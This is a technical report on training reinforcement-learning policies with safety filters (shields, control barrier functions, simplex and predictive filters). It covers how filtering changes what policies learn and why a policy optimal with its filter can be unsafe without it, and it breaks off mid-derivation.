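# Training with a Safety Filter: What Policies Learn, and What Happens When the Filter Is Removed or Changed

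## What is a safety filter, and why put one in the training loop?

A safety filter checks each action a controller proposes and blocks or replaces any that could lead to a safety violation. Aerospace engineers call this kind of monitoring and overriding run time assurance (RTA). The controller can be a person. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote et al., 2021) describes a student F-16 pilot who passed out over Arizona in May 2016 while turning at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. Its automatic ground-collision avoidance system then rolled the wings level and pulled the nose up, recovering the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

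Increasingly, the controller is a neural network that has learned its task by trial and error. Engineers can turn the filter on only after training or run it from the start of training, and the choice affects what the network learns.

### Reinforcement learning

The trial-and-error method is reinforcement learning. A program, the agent, receives a description of the current situation (the state), picks an action, and gets back a new state and a number (the reward). Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2025), in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, use a delivery drone as their running example. The drone earns a reward for reaching its target, loses some for every collision, and loses a little with each step so that it does not dawdle. The rule that maps states to actions is the policy, and training adjusts the policy to raise the return, which is the sum of all future rewards with later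 ones counting for less:

$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

Here $r_k$ is the reward at step $k$, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor, usually a little below 1. The standard description of such a problem is a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward function, and a rule that gives the probability of each next state based only on the current state and action. The agent usually starts without knowing that rule or the reward function, so it has to try actions, including some that turn out badly.

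Each step produces a record of the state, action, next state and reward, and algorithms differ in which records they can use. On-policy algorithms need records produced by the current policy, while off-policy algorithms can also learn from records produced by other policies (Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig, 2024, *Safety Filtering While Training*). Proximal policy optimization (PPO) is the usual example of an on-policy algorithm, and soft actor-critic (SAC) of an off-policy one. The difference matters here because a filter can replace the policy's action with one the policy did not choose.

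### Why checking the next step is not enough

A filter that forbids only actions that cause an immediate violation would fail, because a violation can become unavoidable before it happens. Hobbs and colleagues illustrate this with a car two feet from a wall and moving toward it at 100 miles per hour. The car satisfies every constraint because it has not hit anything yet, but no driver can prevent the crash.

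They separate the constraint set, the states that break no rule at this moment, from the safe set, the states from which some sequence of actions keeps the system within the rules for all future time. For the car the safe set has an exact form. Let $d$ be the distance to the wall and $v$ the speed towards it, and choose units in which the hardest braking takes one unit of speed off per second. The car then needs a distance of $v^2/2$ to stop, so a state is safe only if

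$$h = 2d - v^2 \ge 0,$$

which makes $\sqrt{2d}$ the highest safe speed. Take a car 8 units away at speed 4, exactly on the boundary. A filter that looks one second ahead will approve coasting, since the car ends up 4 units from the wall with no harm done. But at speed 4 it now needs 8 units to stop. A filter that knows the safe set would have braked a second earlier.

Finding some safe set is easy, but keeping a robot inside it may make the robot useless. A robot that never moves is safe, for example. *The Safety Filter* (Hsu, Hu and Fisac, 2023) describes early self-driving prototypes that gave up on merging into moderately busy traffic and took the off-ramp instead. Engineers would like to have the maximal safe set, which contains every state from which safety is still possible, and a filter that steps in only when an action would take the system out of that set. This is called the perfect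 or least-restrictive filter. Hsu and colleagues note that it can't be computed tractably for most robots of practical interest, so real filters sacrifice some freedom of action, weaken the safety guarantee, or need a lot of computing time.

### The main kinds of filter

Every filter in Hsu and colleagues' review has a monitor that checks the proposed action and a way of intervening. Both rely on a fallback, a strategy that would keep the system safe if it took over. Families of filters differ mostly in how they get these parts.

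In computer science, a shield is computed from a formal specification and a model of the environment, usually one with finitely many states. The specification is a sentence in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about how events unfold over time, such as "the drone never collides with an obstacle". Könighofer and colleagues compute the shield by treating the problem as a game against a hostile environment. The algorithm marks every collision state, then keeps marking states from which the environment can force the drone into a marked state, until there are no more to mark. The unmarked states are the winning region, and the shield allows only actions that keep the drone inside it. When guarding against the worst case would forbid nearly every action, a probabilistic shield instead allows an action if the agent could still keep the chance of disaster within a set number of steps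 at or below a threshold. However, repeated actions can push the total risk above that threshold. Suppose the threshold is 10 percent over four steps and one action carries a 10 percent risk each time. The shield allows it at every step, because the agent could avoid any further risk afterwards, but an agent that takes it four times runs a risk of about 34 percent.

The simplex design is cruder. It switches to a backup controller when the proposed action would take the system out of the safe set. The backup is simple enough for engineers to verify and usually worse at the task. An explicit version uses a safe set that engineers computed in advance, while an implicit version simulates the backup manoeuvre each time it checks an action. Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022), in *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, built an implicit version for a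 pendulum that has to stay upright. The filter simulates the proposed action for one step and then the backup controller for up to 100 steps. If the pendulum tips too far at any point in the simulation, the backup takes over immediately.

A control barrier function (CBF) gives a gentler correction. It is a function $h$ of the state, non-negative inside the safe set like the one for the car, together with a limit on how fast it may fall:

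$$\dot h \ge -\alpha h,$$

where $\dot h$ is the rate of change of $h$ and $\alpha$ is a positive constant (the general definition allows other increasing functions of $h$). The closer the system is to the edge, the more slowly it may approach. For a vehicle whose speed the controller sets directly, with $h$ as the distance to the wall and $\alpha$ at 0.5 per second, the rule permits 10 metres per second at a distance of 20 metres and 1 metre per second at 2 metres. The filter then finds the permitted action nearest to the proposed one, usually by solving a quadratic program, a standard type of optimisation problem. At 20 metres a proposed 8 metres per second passes untouched and a proposed 12 becomes 10. Aerospace papers call this active set invariance filtering. Its weak point is the function itself: Hsu and colleagues describe finding a valid $h$ for a given system as often nontrivial,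 and the known methods scale poorly to complicated robots.

Predictive filters plan ahead instead of using an explicit description of the safe set. At each step, the filter searches for a plan, a fixed number of steps long, whose first action is as close as possible to the proposed one. The plan must satisfy the constraints throughout and end in a small region already known to be safe, such as standing still. The filter applies that first action, then plans again. If the search fails, it can continue with the last plan that worked. *A predictive safety filter for learning-based racing control* (2021) applies the idea to autonomous and assisted racing, where the filter must check each command in real time while the car is near its physical limits. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues, who use this type of filter on a small quadrotor, point out that it tends to need more computation during operation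 than other filters and less beforehand.

Reachability-based filters come closest to the perfect one. They use a value function, which gives the smallest margin from failure that the system will ever have if the controller acts optimally under the worst possible disturbances (wind, wear, errors in the model). The states with a non-negative value are exactly the maximal safe set. The filter allows an action if the worst-case next state has a non-negative value, and otherwise substitutes the safest action available. Computing the value function exactly takes computation that grows exponentially with the number of state variables. Hsu and colleagues put the practical limit at six continuous variables, and a walking robot has many more. Researchers therefore train neural networks to approximate the value function, which extends the method to such robots but can lose the safety guarantee. Some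 filters also combine methods from different families. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026), a paper on robots in competitive games, uses a learned safety estimate to search for a certified action near the proposed one and switches to a learned fallback policy if the search finds none.

All of these guarantees hold only relative to a model. Könighofer and colleagues give the example of a shield that keeps the system out of every state marked "collision" but cannot correct for a camera that misidentifies an object. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) adds that, in practice, the filter must meet the control deadline, use fresh state estimates, and have a feasible alternative available.

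### Two actions and two controllers

With a filter in place there are two actions at every step. The proposed action is what the policy outputs, and the executed action is what reaches the environment. An intervention is an event in which they differ, and the correction is the difference between them. Hobbs and colleagues write "desired" and "actual" for the same pair, Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues "uncertified" and "certified". (Some filters instead remove the unsafe actions before the policy chooses, so that it can only propose safe ones.)

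The policy alone is also easy to confuse with the policy plus its filter, which Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, call the executed or filtered policy. A policy that commands full throttle towards the wall in every state is still safe behind a sound filter, because the guarantee that Hobbs and colleagues describe holds whatever the primary controller does. A spotless safety record for the policy and filter together is therefore no evidence that the policy is safe alone.

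### Reasons to filter during training

The first reason to use a safety filter during training is to prevent accidents. An industrial arm that learns by trying arbitrary movements can wreck itself or hurt a worker, and a penalty for collisions does not prevent the early ones, because the agent has to collide to receive the penalty. In a demonstration by Könighofer and colleagues, a drone had to deliver packages while a second drone, modeled as hostile, might fly into it. In results averaged over five training runs, the agent without a shield accumulated collisions before it learned to avoid them, while the shielded agent had none. Preventing collisions matters most when training on real hardware. Most training of this kind still happens in simulators, where a crash wastes only computing time.

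Filtering may also reduce the amount of experience an agent needs. An agent that keeps crashing spends much of its training on failures, and in the same demonstration the shielded agent reached a similar reward in a fraction of the time. But a filter that is too strict can hold the agent back. In a second test, Könighofer and colleagues gave the drone a 5 percent chance of being blown off course in each cell and tried three shields, with risk thresholds of 0, 3 and 5 percent over 20 steps. Agents with the 3 and 5 percent shields learned faster and earned more reward than the unshielded agent. The zero-risk shield sent the drone the long way round a building and lowered its final reward. Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025) similarly argue in *CBF-RL* that filtering can restrict exploration so much that a complicated robot never discovers efficient ways to move.

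Claims that filtered agents learn faster need checking case by case. When Hamilton and colleagues tried to replicate published work on safe reinforcement learning from its source code, they found comparisons that favoured the safe method. Some gave only the safe agents easier starting positions, and others tuned only the safe agents' settings. Once they corrected for this, almost all of the claimed improvements disappeared. These findings don't affect the point about accidents.

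The remaining reason to train with the filter is to give the policy experience with it. If the filter will be used at deployment, a policy trained without it will face its corrections for the first time there. The policy may repeatedly push against a constraint and be stopped, causing a jerky oscillation that control engineers call chattering. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues tested this on a real Crazyflie quadrotor. A PPO controller trained without the filter tracked its reference path poorly once the filter was on, while one trained with the filter and a penalty for corrections flew more smoothly and tracked better. Because the second controller also had the penalty, the experiment does not isolate the effect of training with the filter. The reasoning still seems sound, and *FAITH* (2026), which trains policies for high-dimensional robots, also trains through the filter so that the policy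 can adapt to interventions.

### Filter dependence

A policy trained with a filter may also come to depend on it. A driver whose car always brakes in time doesn't need to learn when to brake, and a policy whose filter always corrects its unsafe actions may never learn to avoid them. Such a policy is safe and successful with its filter but markedly worse without it, which this report calls filter dependence. Hamilton and colleagues test for it by running the same trained policy with and without the filter. In one of their settings, a simulated spacecraft has to dock with another in two dimensions. PPO agents trained there with an implicit simplex filter and no penalty for interventions succeeded in 92 percent of trials with the filter on and 34 percent with it off. Filter dependence does not always appear, however. On the pendulum, agents trained the same way succeeded every time with or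 without the filter.

Whether a policy's reliance on the filter matters depends on whether the filter is kept at deployment. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues say that this reliance is not a problem if the filter stays, and they assume that it does. Oh and colleagues recommend training and deploying with the same filter, the most permissive one available, and *Turning Safety into Competence* describes using the same filter in both phases as critical. Yang and colleagues remove the filter at deployment because their humanoid robot has little spare computing power, tight real-time limits and noisy state estimates, all of which make a runtime filter hard to rely on. They filter only in simulation, add a reward term that steers the policy away from interventions, and then have the robot climb real stairs without the filter.

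## What does the learner see under preemptive and post-posed filtering?

A reinforcement learning algorithm learns about its environment only from the records it trains on, and a filter changes those records. A preemptive filter removes unsafe actions before the policy picks one, so the records contain no unsafe choices. A post-posed filter replaces an unsafe action after the policy has picked it, so an engineer must decide which of the two actions to store and with what reward. That decision largely determines what the policy can learn about the blocked action.

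Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) described both arrangements in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*. They compute the shield in almost the same way for both, but place it at a different point in the loop between agent and environment.

### Preemptive filtering: the shield acts first

In preemptive filtering, or pre-shielding, the shield acts before the agent at each step. It reads a simplified label of the current state, removes every action after which the environment could force a violation, and passes the remaining actions to the agent. The agent picks one, and the environment executes it and returns the next state and the reward. The shield also receives the chosen action to update its internal state.

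The paper's hot-water tank example shows why a shield may need this memory. The tank holds 100 litres. While the inlet valve is open, 1 to 2 litres flow in each second, and up to 1 litre a second flows out whether the valve is open or closed. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and the valve must keep each new setting for at least three seconds. Above 93 litres the shield forbids opening a closed valve, since three seconds of inflow with no outflow could add 6 litres. At 50 litres the water level allows either setting, but a valve that opened one second ago has to stay open. An agent that sees only the level can't tell whether closing is allowed, so Alshiekh and colleagues give the learner the shield's state as an extra input.

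Under preemptive filtering, the learner sees a new MDP without the unsafe actions. Könighofer and colleagues note that PPO and deep Q-learning (DQN), which trains a network to estimate the value of each action, both have masked versions that accept a list of forbidden actions. Preemptive filtering is simple to build with such a version but can be difficult without one.

### Post-posed filtering: the agent acts first

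In post-posed filtering, or post-shielding, the agent observes the state and may propose any action. The shield passes safe actions to the environment and replaces unsafe ones with safe ones. The agent then receives the next state, the reward and a record of which action was executed, and updates its estimate for that action.

The agent never executed the blocked action, so there is no true reward for it. Alshiekh and colleagues offer two ways for the agent to learn from it anyway. The agent can assign the blocked action a negative reward, and so learn to avoid it without an accident, or give it the reward that the substitute earned. With the second option, unsafe actions can become part of an optimal policy. Alshiekh and colleagues accept this because the shield will always replace those actions with safe ones. They keep the shield on after training in both cases, because even the negative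 reward does not guarantee a final policy free of unsafe actions.

The agent can also submit a ranked list of actions, and the shield executes the highest-ranked safe one. If the whole list is unsafe, the shield picks a safe action from outside it. The agent updates on each blocked action as well as the executed one, so a list of three unsafe actions produces four updates from a single step.

The rule for choosing substitutes has to stay fixed during training. It can be random, as long as the probabilities don't change. The environment and the shield then form one MDP, the filtered MDP, and any algorithm that converges on ordinary MDPs also converges on this one. The convergence argument again assumes that the learner receives the shield's state as input. Safety doesn't depend on that input, and engineers can add a post-posed shield to a policy that has already finished training.

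### What the first experiments found

Alshiekh and colleagues tried shielding in four simulated settings. The first was a pair of grid worlds in which a robot had to visit coloured regions in a set order. The robot used Q-learning, with a table holding one value for each state and action. The 9-by-9 grid had walls and four bombs, on which the robot was not allowed to stay for more than two consecutive steps. The 15-by-9 grid had a second agent circling the centre. Computing the shield took 2 seconds for the 9-by-9 grid and 0.6 seconds for the 15-by-9 grid.

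Only the unshielded robots received negative rewards, and the shielded ones tended to learn faster. On the smaller grid, a shielded robot that proposed a ranked list of three actions and was penalized for corrected actions reached the maximum reward, while an unshielded robot with large penalties for unsafe actions did not. On the larger grid, the penalties seem to have hurt performance. The only shielded robot to find the optimal path there proposed three actions and received no penalty. Robots that proposed a single action or received penalties settled on a worse path.

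In the second setting, a car drove clockwise around a block in a 480-by-480-pixel world, moving 3 pixels per step and turning at most 7.5 degrees. A DQN agent without a shield improved over time but was still crashing at the end of training. The shielded agent, which was not punished when the shield corrected it, learned faster and never crashed. In the Atari game Seaquest, the shield made a submarine surface before its oxygen ran out and stopped it from surfacing with plenty of oxygen and no rescued divers. The shielded agent scored about as well as an unshielded one and broke neither rule. On the water tank, two table-based algorithms, Q-learning and its on-policy relative SARSA, found an optimal policy with or without the shield, but much sooner with it.

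These results support the claim that a shield need not slow learning down. They are weaker evidence of differences between designs, because the paper shows reward curves without reporting how many training runs each curve represents. The shield also stayed on throughout, so the experiments do not show what any of these agents would have done without it.

### Masking, replacement and projection

Filters in the same position can change an action in different ways. Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, reviewed 47 works that guarantee safety during both training and operation and sorted them into three families. Masking is preemptive, while replacement and projection are both post-posed.

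With a finite list of actions, masking sets the probability of each unsafe action to zero and scales up the rest. If $\varphi(s,a)$ is 1 for an action the filter has verified as safe in state $s$ and 0 otherwise, the masked policy is

$$\pi_m(a \mid s) = \frac{\varphi(s,a)\,\pi(a \mid s)}{\sum_{a'} \varphi(s,a')\,\pi(a' \mid s)}.$$

Suppose a policy gives three actions probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the first is unsafe. The masked probabilities are 0, 0.6 and 0.4.

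Continuous actions, such as motor torques, can't be masked by removing unsafe options from a list. Krasowski and colleagues found no existing method for masking them and proposed one that shrinks the whole range of actions onto the safe range. If torques range from −1 to 1 but only those between −0.5 and 0.5 are currently safe, the mask halves every output. An output of 0.8 becomes 0.4, and 0.3 becomes 0.15 even though it was already safe. Without the mask, the same outputs produce different torques, so the output that produced a safe 0.4 would produce an unsafe 0.8. The method also requires the safe range to be a box with the same centre as the full range, which is not the case in many tasks.

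Replacement leaves safe proposed actions unchanged and swaps an unsafe one for a safe one, usually chosen at random or by a backup controller. The simplex design is an example. Jin, Krasowski and Vanneaux (2025), in *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning*, object that neither method accounts for which safe action would serve the task best. Their shield chooses the replacement by simulating several steps ahead with a model of the environment. In grid worlds, even a short look ahead could be enough to find the optimal path.

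Projection picks the safe action closest to the proposed one. Control barrier function filters and predictive filters usually work this way. In the torque example, projection turns 0.8 into 0.5. It needs a measure of distance between actions, and there may not be a meaningful one for a list of actions such as "open valve, close valve".

The three families also give the learner different experience. Suppose an untrained policy picks torques uniformly between −1 and 1. Under projection, a quarter of the executed torques are exactly −0.5 and another quarter exactly 0.5, so the learner gathers much of its data at the two edges of the safe range. If a backup controller replaces unsafe torques with zero, half of the executed torques are zero. Random replacement spreads that half evenly over the safe range, which encourages exploration even late in training, when the policy has begun to favour particular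 actions. Masking by rescaling keeps the shape of the policy's distribution.

### The four training records

After an intervention, two actions could be recorded for training, the proposed action $a$ and the executed action $\tilde a$. The next state $s'$ and the reward $r$ always come from the executed action. Krasowski and colleagues distinguish four ways to train on the step, where $p$ denotes an intervention penalty.

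A small example shows what each does to the learner's estimates. A car is at the edge of its safe set, where braking is safe and coasting is not, and the filter replaces coasting with braking. The policy proposes coasting. Q-learning moves the value of the stored action, $Q(s,a)$, towards the target

$$r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a').$$

If the reward for the braking step is −1, the best value in the next state is 10, and $\gamma$ is 0.9, the target is −1 + 0.9 × 10 = 8. A penalty of 2 lowers the target to 6.

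| Record (name in the survey) | What the learner stores | Value of coasting | Value of braking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposed action ("naive") | $(s, a, s', r)$ | moves towards 8 | no update |
| Proposed action with penalty ("adaption penalty") | $(s, a, s', r - p)$ | moves towards 6 | no update |
| Executed action ("safe action") | $(s, \tilde a, s', r)$ | no update | moves towards 8 |
| Both ("both") | $(s, a, s', r - p)$ and $(s, \tilde a, s', r)$ | moves towards 6 | moves towards 8 |

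With the plain proposed-action record, coasting gets the value of braking. The policy sometimes proposes braking itself, and those steps also give braking a value of 8, so the two actions tie and the learned values don't favor the safe one. If the filter picks its substitutes at random, the unsafe action instead gets the average value of the safe actions. The record accurately describes the car and filter together, but not the car alone, because coasting would not have led to $s'$ without the filter.

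The penalty breaks the tie between coasting and braking, with coasting settling at 6 and braking at 8, so a policy that picks the highest value brakes without the filter's help. But the gap comes entirely from the penalty and is unrelated to how bad the crash would have been.

The executed-action record correctly describes the car, with or without a filter. But it contains nothing about coasting, so coasting keeps its initial value. If the table starts at 0 and braking is worth 8, the policy learns to brake. But if the task gives only negative rewards and braking is worth −8, coasting has the higher value. The agent then proposes coasting whenever it picks the highest-valued action, the filter replaces it every time, and no record ever corrects the 0. The false value also spreads to earlier states, because the maximum in the target includes it. Storing both records avoids this if the penalty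 is large enough.

Both updates that Alshiekh and colleagues suggest include the executed action. One also punishes the blocked action, which matches the survey's "both" option. The other also credits the blocked action with the substitute's reward. This combines the executed-action and unpenalised proposed-action records, a combination that is not on the survey's list.

When the filter masks actions from a finite list, the proposed and executed actions are always the same, so there is no need to choose which one to record. The learner never evaluates coasting in this state. Masked Q-learning excludes unsafe actions both when the agent chooses an action and when it takes the maximum in the target, so an untrained initial value does no harm while the mask is on. Similarly, a policy network usually computes a score for each action and converts the scores into probabilities, and a forbidden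 action's score cancels out of the formula for $\pi_m$. Training in that state therefore does not directly raise or lower the score. Because a neural network shares parameters across states and actions, training elsewhere can still shift the score or value of coasting, but nothing ensures that it shifts in the right direction.

### Why the executed action suits off-policy learning

Q-learning estimates the return that follows when the car brakes in a given state, which does not depend on whether the policy or the filter chose to brake. Off-policy algorithms can therefore learn directly from the executed action.

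On-policy algorithms such as PPO use their records differently. They raise the probability of actions that turned out better than expected and lower it for those that turned out worse. The adjustments are sized for data in which actions appear as often as the policy would choose them, so each record of a rare action gets a larger adjustment to make up for its rarity. Suppose the policy proposes coasting 90 percent of the time and braking 10 percent, but the filter makes the car brake every time. If the records store the executed action, braking appears ten times as often as the policy proposes it, and each record still gets the large adjustment meant for a rare action. If one braking step goes worse than expected, the update lowers the probability of braking and pushes the policy towards coasting, the unsafe action, even though the policy probably proposed coasting at that step.

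Proposed-action records avoid this problem because the policy chose the stored action, so PPO learns correctly how to behave in the filtered MDP. These records suit on-policy learning best, but they leave coasting and braking tied, so without a penalty the policy has no incentive to avoid unsafe proposals.

It is less clear whether the learning algorithm also needs a correction. Krasowski and colleagues cite an analysis of projection by Sebastien Gros and colleagues, who found that Q-learning needs no change when it stores the proposed action. Gros and colleagues also concluded that methods that adjust the policy directly must include the projection when calculating the update for learning to be stable. Krasowski and colleagues leave open whether this matters in practice or whether a penalty is enough.

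### How the options compared in a benchmark

Krasowski and colleagues tested the three families with the same safe set on two simulated balancing tasks, an inverted pendulum and a quadrotor that moves in a vertical plane. They trained each combination of family and task ten times with each of five algorithms: TD3, SAC, DQN, and continuous and discrete versions of PPO. TD3 and SAC are off-policy and use continuous actions. The main comparison used random replacement.

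Every filtered agent stayed safe throughout, while the unfiltered agents still violated safety constraints after their learning had levelled off. On the quadrotor, with the plain proposed-action record, replacement earned more reward on average than projection or masking, and it changed fewer actions than projection did. The paper attributes projection's weaker results partly to its use of actions on the edge of the safe range. Such an action often leads to a state with few safe actions, so several unsafe proposals in a row can leave almost none. Small numerical errors also sometimes made the search for the nearest safe action fail.

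The penalised record gave the highest reward and the fewest interventions for both replacement and projection, and on average it outperformed the unfiltered agents. Executed-action records, alone or in the "both" form, improved results with projection but worsened them with replacement. The authors attribute the harm to replacement moving the action further from the proposal, which makes the stored action less likely to be one the policy would have chosen. The harm was clearest with PPO, as expected from the reasoning about on-policy learning.

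The ranking of the families is less well supported than the findings on records. Both tasks involve holding a simple system steady, and the averages combine very different algorithms. Masking did well on the pendulum but gave mixed results on the quadrotor, where the authors' rescaling method may have been too restrictive. Other studies in the survey also make the ranking less clear. One on energy management found that a backup controller worked better than random replacement, and one on adaptive cruise control found that agents learned slightly faster with masking than with projection. Krasowski and colleagues call for tests on harder tasks before anyone draws firm conclusions.

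Published advice still conflicts on which record to train on. Könighofer and colleagues warn that a post-posed shield can break the association between an action and its reward, and they recommend tying the reward to the executed action. They do not limit this advice to off-policy algorithms. The benchmark results suggest limiting it, at least for replacement, because PPO did markedly worse when trained on the executed action. Krasowski and colleagues recommend the penalised record where possible and the executed action only for off-policy learning. A constant penalty was enough in their tasks, but it may need careful tuning elsewhere. *Reducing Safety Interventions in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Thumm, Pelat and Althoff, 2023) trained a shielded PPO agent on a simulated robot task. A penalty of 0.01 did not change how often the agent used the shield, while a penalty of 0.1 made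 it avoid the shield above all else.

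## Why can a policy be optimal with its filter and unsafe without it?

In the car example, coasting and braking ended up with the same value when the records stored the proposed action without a penalty, because the filter turned both into braking. This tie follows from the decision problem a learner faces when its actions pass through a filter, so it remains even if the learner solves that problem perfectly.

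### The filtered MDP

Oh and colleagues start from a problem in which the agent must maximize its return while avoiding a set of failure states with probability 1. This is stricter than the constrained MDP, the usual formulation in safe reinforcement learning, which limits only expected violations and so permits a failure on an individual run.

Let $\Omega^*$ be the maximal safe set, and call an action safe in state $s$ if every possible next state lies in $\Omega^*$. Let $\phi(s,a)$ be the action the filter executes when the policy proposes $a$. A filter is perfect if $\phi(s,a)$ is safe for every proposal and $\phi(s,a) = a$ whenever $a$ is safe. This definition allows any safe action to replace an unsafe one.

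In the filtered MDP, the transition probabilities and rewards are those of the executed action:

$$P_\phi(s' \mid s,a) = P(s' \mid s, \phi(s,a)), \qquad r_\phi(s,a) = r(s, \phi(s,a)).$$

The learner can still propose any action, including unsafe ones, but its environment contains only the states in $\Omega^*$. Oh et al. compare this environment to a "bubble-wrapped" one.

### What the theorem guarantees

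Their theorem assumes that a perfect filter exists and that every training episode starts inside $\Omega^*$. It also assumes that the rewards are bounded and that the filter, transition probabilities and rewards don't change over time. Under these assumptions, the theorem makes three claims.

First, training is safe with any learning algorithm, because each episode starts in $\Omega^*$ and every executed action keeps the agent there.

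Convergence results for ordinary MDPs also carry over to the filtered MDP, as they did for the post-posed shields of Alshiekh and colleagues. The algorithm's usual conditions, such as sufficient exploration, must still hold in the filtered MDP.

The last claim concerns any policy whose return in the filtered MDP is within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible. When such a policy runs with the same filter, it is safe, and its return is within $\varepsilon$ of the best that any safe policy could achieve in the original problem.

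The proof compares the equations that define the best return in each problem. In the original problem, the agent picks the best of the safe actions. In the filtered MDP it picks the best of all proposals, but each proposal counts only as the action the filter executes. Those executed actions are exactly the safe ones: the filter never executes anything else, and the agent can obtain any safe action by proposing it. For any estimate $V$ of future value, therefore,

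$$\max_{a \in A}\big[r(s,\phi(s,a)) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}\,V(s')\big] = \max_{a \in A_{\text{safe}}(s)}\big[r(s,a) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}\,V(s')\big],$$

where $s'$ follows the executed action on each side. The two problems share one equation for the optimal value, and because $\gamma$ is below 1 the equation has a single solution. The best return is the same in both.

Filtering therefore need not lower the performance a policy can reach, a common worry, as long as the filter is perfect. A filter that also blocks some safe actions shrinks the set on the right-hand side, and the best return can fall, as it did for the drone that a zero-risk shield sent the long way round a building. The theorem also assumes that uncertainty is bounded. If a gust of wind could be arbitrarily strong, every action might carry some tiny chance of failure, and no state would count as safe.

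### The Safety Gymnasium experiments

Oh and colleagues tested the theory on Safety Gymnasium, a standard collection of simulated tasks for safe reinforcement learning. A small two-wheeled car had either to reach a goal without touching four pillars or the surrounding wall, or to drive quickly around a circle inside a walled square. The goal task had 72 sensor readings and the circle task had 40, too many to compute an exact safety value function, so they trained neural networks to approximate the function and a fallback policy. They built two filters from these networks. The value-based filter used the network's estimate of whether the proposed action was safe. The rollout filter simulated the proposed action followed by up to 100 steps of the fallback, and allowed the action only if the car could stop safely.

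They trained SAC agents with each filter and compared them with two unfiltered baselines: SAC with episodes that ended at the first violation, and constrained policy optimization (CPO), which sets a budget for expected violations. Across five training runs per method, agents with the rollout filter had no violations on either task. Agents with the value-based filter had some because of errors in the network, but fewer than either baseline. On the goal task, the filtered agents matched the baselines' final return. On the circle task, agents with the rollout filter learned faster and earned a clearly higher return.

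These results are consistent with the theorem, although two tasks with one simulated car are a narrow test. The violation counts cover only the training of the task policy, which took 100,000 steps for the goal task and 150,000 for the circle task. They exclude the 2 million steps used to train the fallback policy.

The theorem proves that the executed policy, which is the policy combined with its filter, is safe and near-optimal. The executed policy's probability of taking an action is the total probability of all the proposals that the filter maps to that action. The theorem places no condition on the proposals. None of the experiments ran the policy without the filter.

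### Policies that earn the same return

Consider two policies, $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$, that make different proposals, and suppose that the filter turns both proposals into the same executed action in every state. Start them in the same state. They execute the same action, so they get the same reward and have the same probabilities of reaching each next state. The same is true at the next step, and at every step after it. Hence

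$$V_\phi^{\pi_1}(s) = V_\phi^{\pi_2}(s) \quad \text{for every } s \text{ in } \Omega^*.$$

If the policies choose at random, the condition is that they execute each action with the same probability.

Every policy $\pi$ therefore has the same return under the filter as a safe policy that proposes $\phi(s,\pi(s))$, the action the filter would have executed. The filter leaves the safe policy's proposals unchanged. Maximising return alone does not favour the safe policy over the original, so which one the algorithm finds depends on incidental factors such as the network's initial weights and random exploration.

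An unsafe proposal can be optimal only if the filter replaces it with the best safe action. If the filter responds to an excessive speed by stopping the robot, when a moderate speed would have earned more reward, then training discourages the unsafe proposal. This helps explain why the task policies described in *Turning Safety into Competence* learn to "cooperate with the filter" by avoiding unnecessary overrides. Projection discourages unsafe proposals less, because it replaces them with an action at the edge of the safe range, which is often where the best safe action lies. But policies can also come to depend on a filter with a crude fallback. The spacecraft-docking agents that Hamilton and colleagues trained with a simplex filter did far worse once the filter was off.

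Some designs deliberately separate safety from the task. In *FAITH*, one module learns to filter actions and another learns the task, and the task policy's objective contains no safety term. That is reasonable if engineers deploy both modules. Yang and colleagues, who want to remove the filter, warn that a policy trained only with filtering "may never internalize the constraint".

### A robot approaching a wall

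A robot starts 2 metres from a wall, and its policy sets its speed directly. The robot earns reward for each metre it moves towards the wall, and earlier progress counts for more. The filter caps the robot's speed in metres per second at its distance from the wall in metres. This is the control barrier function rule with $\alpha$ equal to 1 per second.

At the cap, the distance $d$ shrinks at a rate equal to itself:

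$$\dot d = -d, \qquad d(t) = 2e^{-t}.$$

Moving at the cap is optimal because no permitted behaviour brings the robot closer sooner. A policy can do this by proposing the capped speed at each moment, or by always proposing 3 metres per second and letting the filter limit the speed to the cap. The table compares four policies.

| Proposed speed (m/s) | Distance with the filter | Result without the filter |
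|---|---|---|
| Equal to the distance | $2e^{-t}$ | Never reaches the wall |
| The distance plus 0.1 | $2e^{-t}$ | Touches the wall after 3.04 s at 0.1 m/s |
| Always 3 | $2e^{-t}$ | Hits the wall after 0.67 s at 3 m/s |
| Always 10 | $2e^{-t}$ | Hits the wall after 0.2 s at 10 m/s |

With the filter on, all four policies put the robot 0.74 metres from the wall after one second and earn the maximum return, so an engineer watching the robot could not tell the policies apart.

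Adding a large penalty for collisions would not help. The robot never collides during training, so it never receives the penalty, and the four returns stay equal. The unfiltered SAC agents in Safety Gymnasium could learn from violations, because each one ended the episode and they lost all later reward. Their violations declined as training went on. A filtered agent can likewise learn from a penalty for interventions, because it experiences interventions during training.

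The danger can't be judged from the number of interventions either. All the policies in the table except the one that proposes the capped speed trigger the filter continuously, but without it the robot reaches the wall at speeds from 0.1 to 10 metres per second, depending on the policy. A policy that proposes a speed of 1.1 times the distance also triggers the filter continuously, yet without it the robot never reaches the wall.

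### Why the gradient vanishes

The same indifference appears in the calculations that train a policy. Many algorithms for continuous actions use two networks: an actor, which is the policy, and a critic, which estimates the value of actions. Training calculates how the critic's estimate would change if the action changed slightly, then adjusts the actor to raise that estimate. When the filter is treated as the actor's last step, this calculation must include how the filter's output changes with the action the actor proposes.

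Suppose the filter projects the action onto the safe side of one linear limit. Write $u$ for the proposed action, and let the limit be $a^\top u \le b$, where $a$ now stands for the normal, a vector at right angles to the limit. If the proposal exceeds the limit, the nearest safe action is

$$\Phi(u) = u - \frac{a^\top u - b}{|a|^2}\,a.$$

The Jacobian, the matrix that converts a small change in the proposal into the resulting change in the executed action, is

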